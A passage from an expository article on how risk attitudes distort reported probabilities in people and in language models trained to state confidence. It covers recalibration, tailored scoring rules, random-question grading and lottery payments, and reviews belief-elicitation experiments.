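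Charoenphakdee and colleagues first tested the inverse on artificial data with known probabilities. It reduced the calibration error almost to zero, while the usual one-parameter correction left a large error. On real images, the inverse substantially reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) in most settings, but increased it for ordinary training on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It worked less well for larger networks and smaller datasets. They suggest that these networks had overfitted and become overconfident, which partly cancelled the underconfidence from focal loss.

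The same problem can affect a language model that has not finished training. Suppose its belief is 0.75, it starts out reporting 0.95, and the log score at α = 1 pushes it toward 0.63. If training stops when the report reaches 0.75, the uncorrected report is already correct, and the inverse would change it to 0.9. An inverse corrects the best report, so it helps only if the model's report is close to that one. Later work on language models, such as that of Damani and colleagues, has mostly avoided the need for an inverse by starting from a proper score.

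### Recalibrating on held-out questions

A developer who doesn't know how training distorted the model's reported confidence can estimate the correction from questions not used in training. If the model is right on 90% of the questions where it reports 0.68, the developer replaces 0.68 with 0.9. With 100 such questions, that estimate has a standard error of 0.03. This method works whether or not training has finished, because it corrects the confidence the model actually reports.

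A simpler method, temperature scaling, multiplies the logit of every report by one fitted number. For the log score under exponential utility, the right multiplier is 1 + α for every belief, so this method can undo the distortion completely. For the Brier score at α = 4, the right multiplier is 3 near a belief of 0.5 and 2.6 at a belief of 0.99, so a single number works only approximately.

Recalibration makes each reported confidence match how often the model is right, but it cannot separate beliefs that the aggregate score has merged into a single report. Suppose a worst-half objective has led a model to report 0.5 on two equally large groups of questions, which it gets right 90% and 60% of the time. Recalibration changes every report to 0.75, which is calibrated across the two groups but doesn't distinguish the easier questions from the harder ones. If the harder group later makes up 80%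 of the questions, the model is right only 66% of the time, so 0.75 is too high.

If the model reports a different confidence for each degree of belief, the correction remains valid when the proportions of easy and hard questions change. New kinds of questions can still make the corrected confidence inaccurate, as they can after training with a proper score. The developer must estimate the correction again if the aggregate changes, even if only the number of items averaged along a curve changes.

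Offerman and colleagues (2009) propose a method for correcting the probabilities people report. It first measures how people distort their reports on events with known probabilities, then uses this to correct their reports on other events. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, Hossain and Okui (2009) raise a similar objection to this method, pointing out that it fails if people's attitude to risk differs between the two steps.

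### Scores tailored to the curve

A developer who knows the curve can build it into the score. In 1969 Winkler proposed applying the inverse of the utility curve to a proper score, as Carvalho explains. The curve then cancels its own inverse, and what remains is the expected value of the proper score. For exponential utility and the Brier score, this gives

−(1/α) ln(k + (r − x)²),

where k is any positive constant that keeps the logarithm finite.

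The same score works for the total of many independent items, because with an exponential curve the best report for each item doesn't depend on the others. But the score has to match the curve that is actually applied. With k = 1, if no curve is applied, the score designed for α = 1 makes 0.94 the best report for a belief of 0.9.

Other curves don't separate in this way. In Carvalho's example, the utility is logarithmic and the tailored score is the probability that the report gave to what happened. With a single item, the best report is therefore the true belief. But if a second item has a report fixed at 0.5, it adds 0.5 to the total score whatever happens, and the best report for a belief of 0.7 on the first item becomes 0.9.

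Tailoring could also repair the risk-sensitive objective of Jiang and colleagues when each response has its own outcome. If the reward is

R = (1/β) ln(2 + x − (r − x)²),

then exp(βR) is the reward of Damani and colleagues plus 2, and the honest report is best even at β = 2. If all the responses share one outcome, however, the same reward turns a belief of 0.7 into a report of 0.58. The developer therefore has to know how the outcomes are related as well as the value of β.

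Liu and Saona describe every rule that is proper at a given α. They transform each payment s into e^(−αs) and show that the rule is proper exactly when the transformed payments lie on lines that touch a positive concave function G from above:

s(r, x) = −(1/α) ln[G(r) + g(r)(x − r)],

where g(r) is the slope of the line at r. Choosing G(r) = k + r(1 − r) gives the tailored Brier score above. As α approaches zero, bounded rules of this kind that settle to a limit become ordinary proper rules.

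They also look for rules that are proper at every α, which the designer could use without knowing α. Apart from some freedom at reports of exactly 0 and 1, such a rule can only ignore the report or pay one fixed amount when the outcome reported as more likely happens and a smaller fixed amount when it doesn't. Reports of 0.51 and 0.99 therefore earn the same, and the designer can learn only which outcome the reporter thinks is more likely.

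A reporter with a very large α considers almost nothing but the lower of the two possible payments. If one report had a higher minimum payment than another, this reporter would choose it regardless of their belief, so every report between 0 and 1 must have the same minimum. If two reports reach that minimum on the same outcome, they must also pay the same on the other outcome, or every reporter would prefer the one that pays more. This leaves at most two different pairs of payments.

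A rule that motivates research can be just as uninformative. Liu and Saona look for the rule, with payments between 0 and 1, that makes a reporter willing to bear the highest cost for information. Under one such rule, a report affects the payment only by being above or below the reporter's initial belief. The reporter then has the strongest reason to find out more but no reason to state exactly what they found.

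A single curve often can't fully describe a person's attitude to risk. *Lossed in translation* (2015) argues that loss aversion explains why people with moderate beliefs often report exactly 0.5, and modifies the score to offset this aversion. In an experiment, the modified score eliminated uninformative reports and led people to report their true beliefs.

### Grading one question at random

Instead of applying a curve U to the total, an evaluator can draw one of the n questions at random and apply the curve to its score alone. The expected result is

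(1/n) × (E[U(S₁)] + E[U(S₂)] + … + E[U(Sₙ)]),

where Sᵢ is the score on question i. Each report affects one term, so correlation between questions and the level of the total no longer matter. An objective based on the lowest score in the set becomes honest, because the lowest of one score is the score itself.

However, the curve remains and now has its full effect, as it would on a one-question test. Drawing one question doesn't fix the ECE either, because on a single question the ECE is |r − x|, which is lowest on average at a report of 0 or 1.

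Experimenters often pay people for one randomly chosen task. Oechssler and Sofianos (2019) note in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality* that this gives the right incentives under fairly mild conditions. They also cite two experiments in which people received the average of many draws and behaved in a much more risk-neutral way. This fits the way averaging brings an exponential curve closer to a straight line.

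### Paying in chances of a prize

The evaluator can remove the curve's effect by turning the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. In Hossain and Okui's version, the evaluator draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and awards the prize if the squared error is below it. The chance of winning is then 1 − (r − x)². Winning and losing are the only possible results, as with the random pass mark and the ELF competition, so the curve no longer matters. A model with a belief of 0.9 wins 91% of the time if it reports that belief, 90.4% if it reports 0.82 and 75% if it reports 0.5.

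With many questions, the evaluator can hold a separate lottery for each. If the questions are independent, honest reports are best under any increasing function of the number of prizes, because an extra prize is worth the same on average whether a given answer is right or wrong. If the questions are correlated, that average value can differ between the two cases. The evaluator can avoid this by drawing one question at random and holding a single lottery on it. There is then at most one prize, so neither the correlation nor the curvature of the function affects which report is best.

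The lottery still relies on the prize being worth the same whichever outcome occurs. If the prize is worth twice as much when the event happens, the reported odds double, and someone who believes the probability is 0.75 reports 0.86. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) shows how one extra question can reveal the direction of such a distortion. Suppose a Democrat has reported the probability that the Democratic candidate will win. The experimenter then offers a choice between two coin tosses. The first gives both the prize and a donation to the candidate's campaign on one side of the coin, and nothing on the other. The second gives the prize on one side and the donation on the other. A person who chooses the first values the prize more if the candidate wins, so their report was higher than their belief.

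The lottery makes the training signal much noisier. Distinguishing a report of 0.75 from one of 0.70 takes about 1,200 items with the Brier score, but about 25,000 with lottery prizes, even if the same random number is used for both reports each time.

### Experiments with lotteries

Researchers have disagreed since the 1990s about whether paying people in lottery tickets makes them risk-neutral. Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1995), in *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, found that people paid in lottery tickets departed further from risk neutrality than people paid in money. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2013), in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries*, used a simpler experiment and found that lottery tickets produced a significant shift toward risk neutrality. Oechssler and Sofianos later found no noticeable effect. In two standard tests with 119 people,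 34% of choices were risk-neutral in one and 17% in the other, similar to earlier studies in the same laboratory that paid money.

Those experiments asked people to choose between gambles, whereas Hossain and Okui asked 153 students for the probability of drawing a ball of a given colour from an urn with known contents. The mean squared error of the reports was 106 squared percentage points with the lottery and 170 with quadratic payments in money. Students who were more risk-averse moved their reports toward 50% under the money payments but not under the lottery. *Replication*, which closely repeated the experiment but gave each person only one of the two methods, also found more accurate reports with the lottery.

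The lottery may still produce many false reports, even if it is better than money payments. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, told students the probability that the computer had selected a red urn and asked them to report it. All the groups in the table had the same lottery and heard that accurate reports would give them the best chance of winning, but they differed in what else they learned about the incentives.

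| Information about the incentives | False reports | False reports when the probability was not 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning chances shown for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Procedure described in words | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| None | 20.6% | 22.5% |

When students saw the winning chances, their false reports tended toward 0.5, but their attitudes to risk did not predict who would misreport. A likelier cause is that a false report can look attractive to anyone who forgets how likely each outcome is. When the true probability of red is 0.8, reporting 0.7 lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if it is blue, but red is four times as likely. The calculator weights the two changes by their probabilities, which may be why it helped.

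*Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which methods with better theoretical incentives did not always give better data than asking people without paying them for accuracy.

This difficulty should matter less for a model trained on the prizes, because training averages over the outcomes whether or not the model understands the lottery. It could return if a developer only describes the lottery in a prompt, since language models often respond poorly to penalties stated in prompts.
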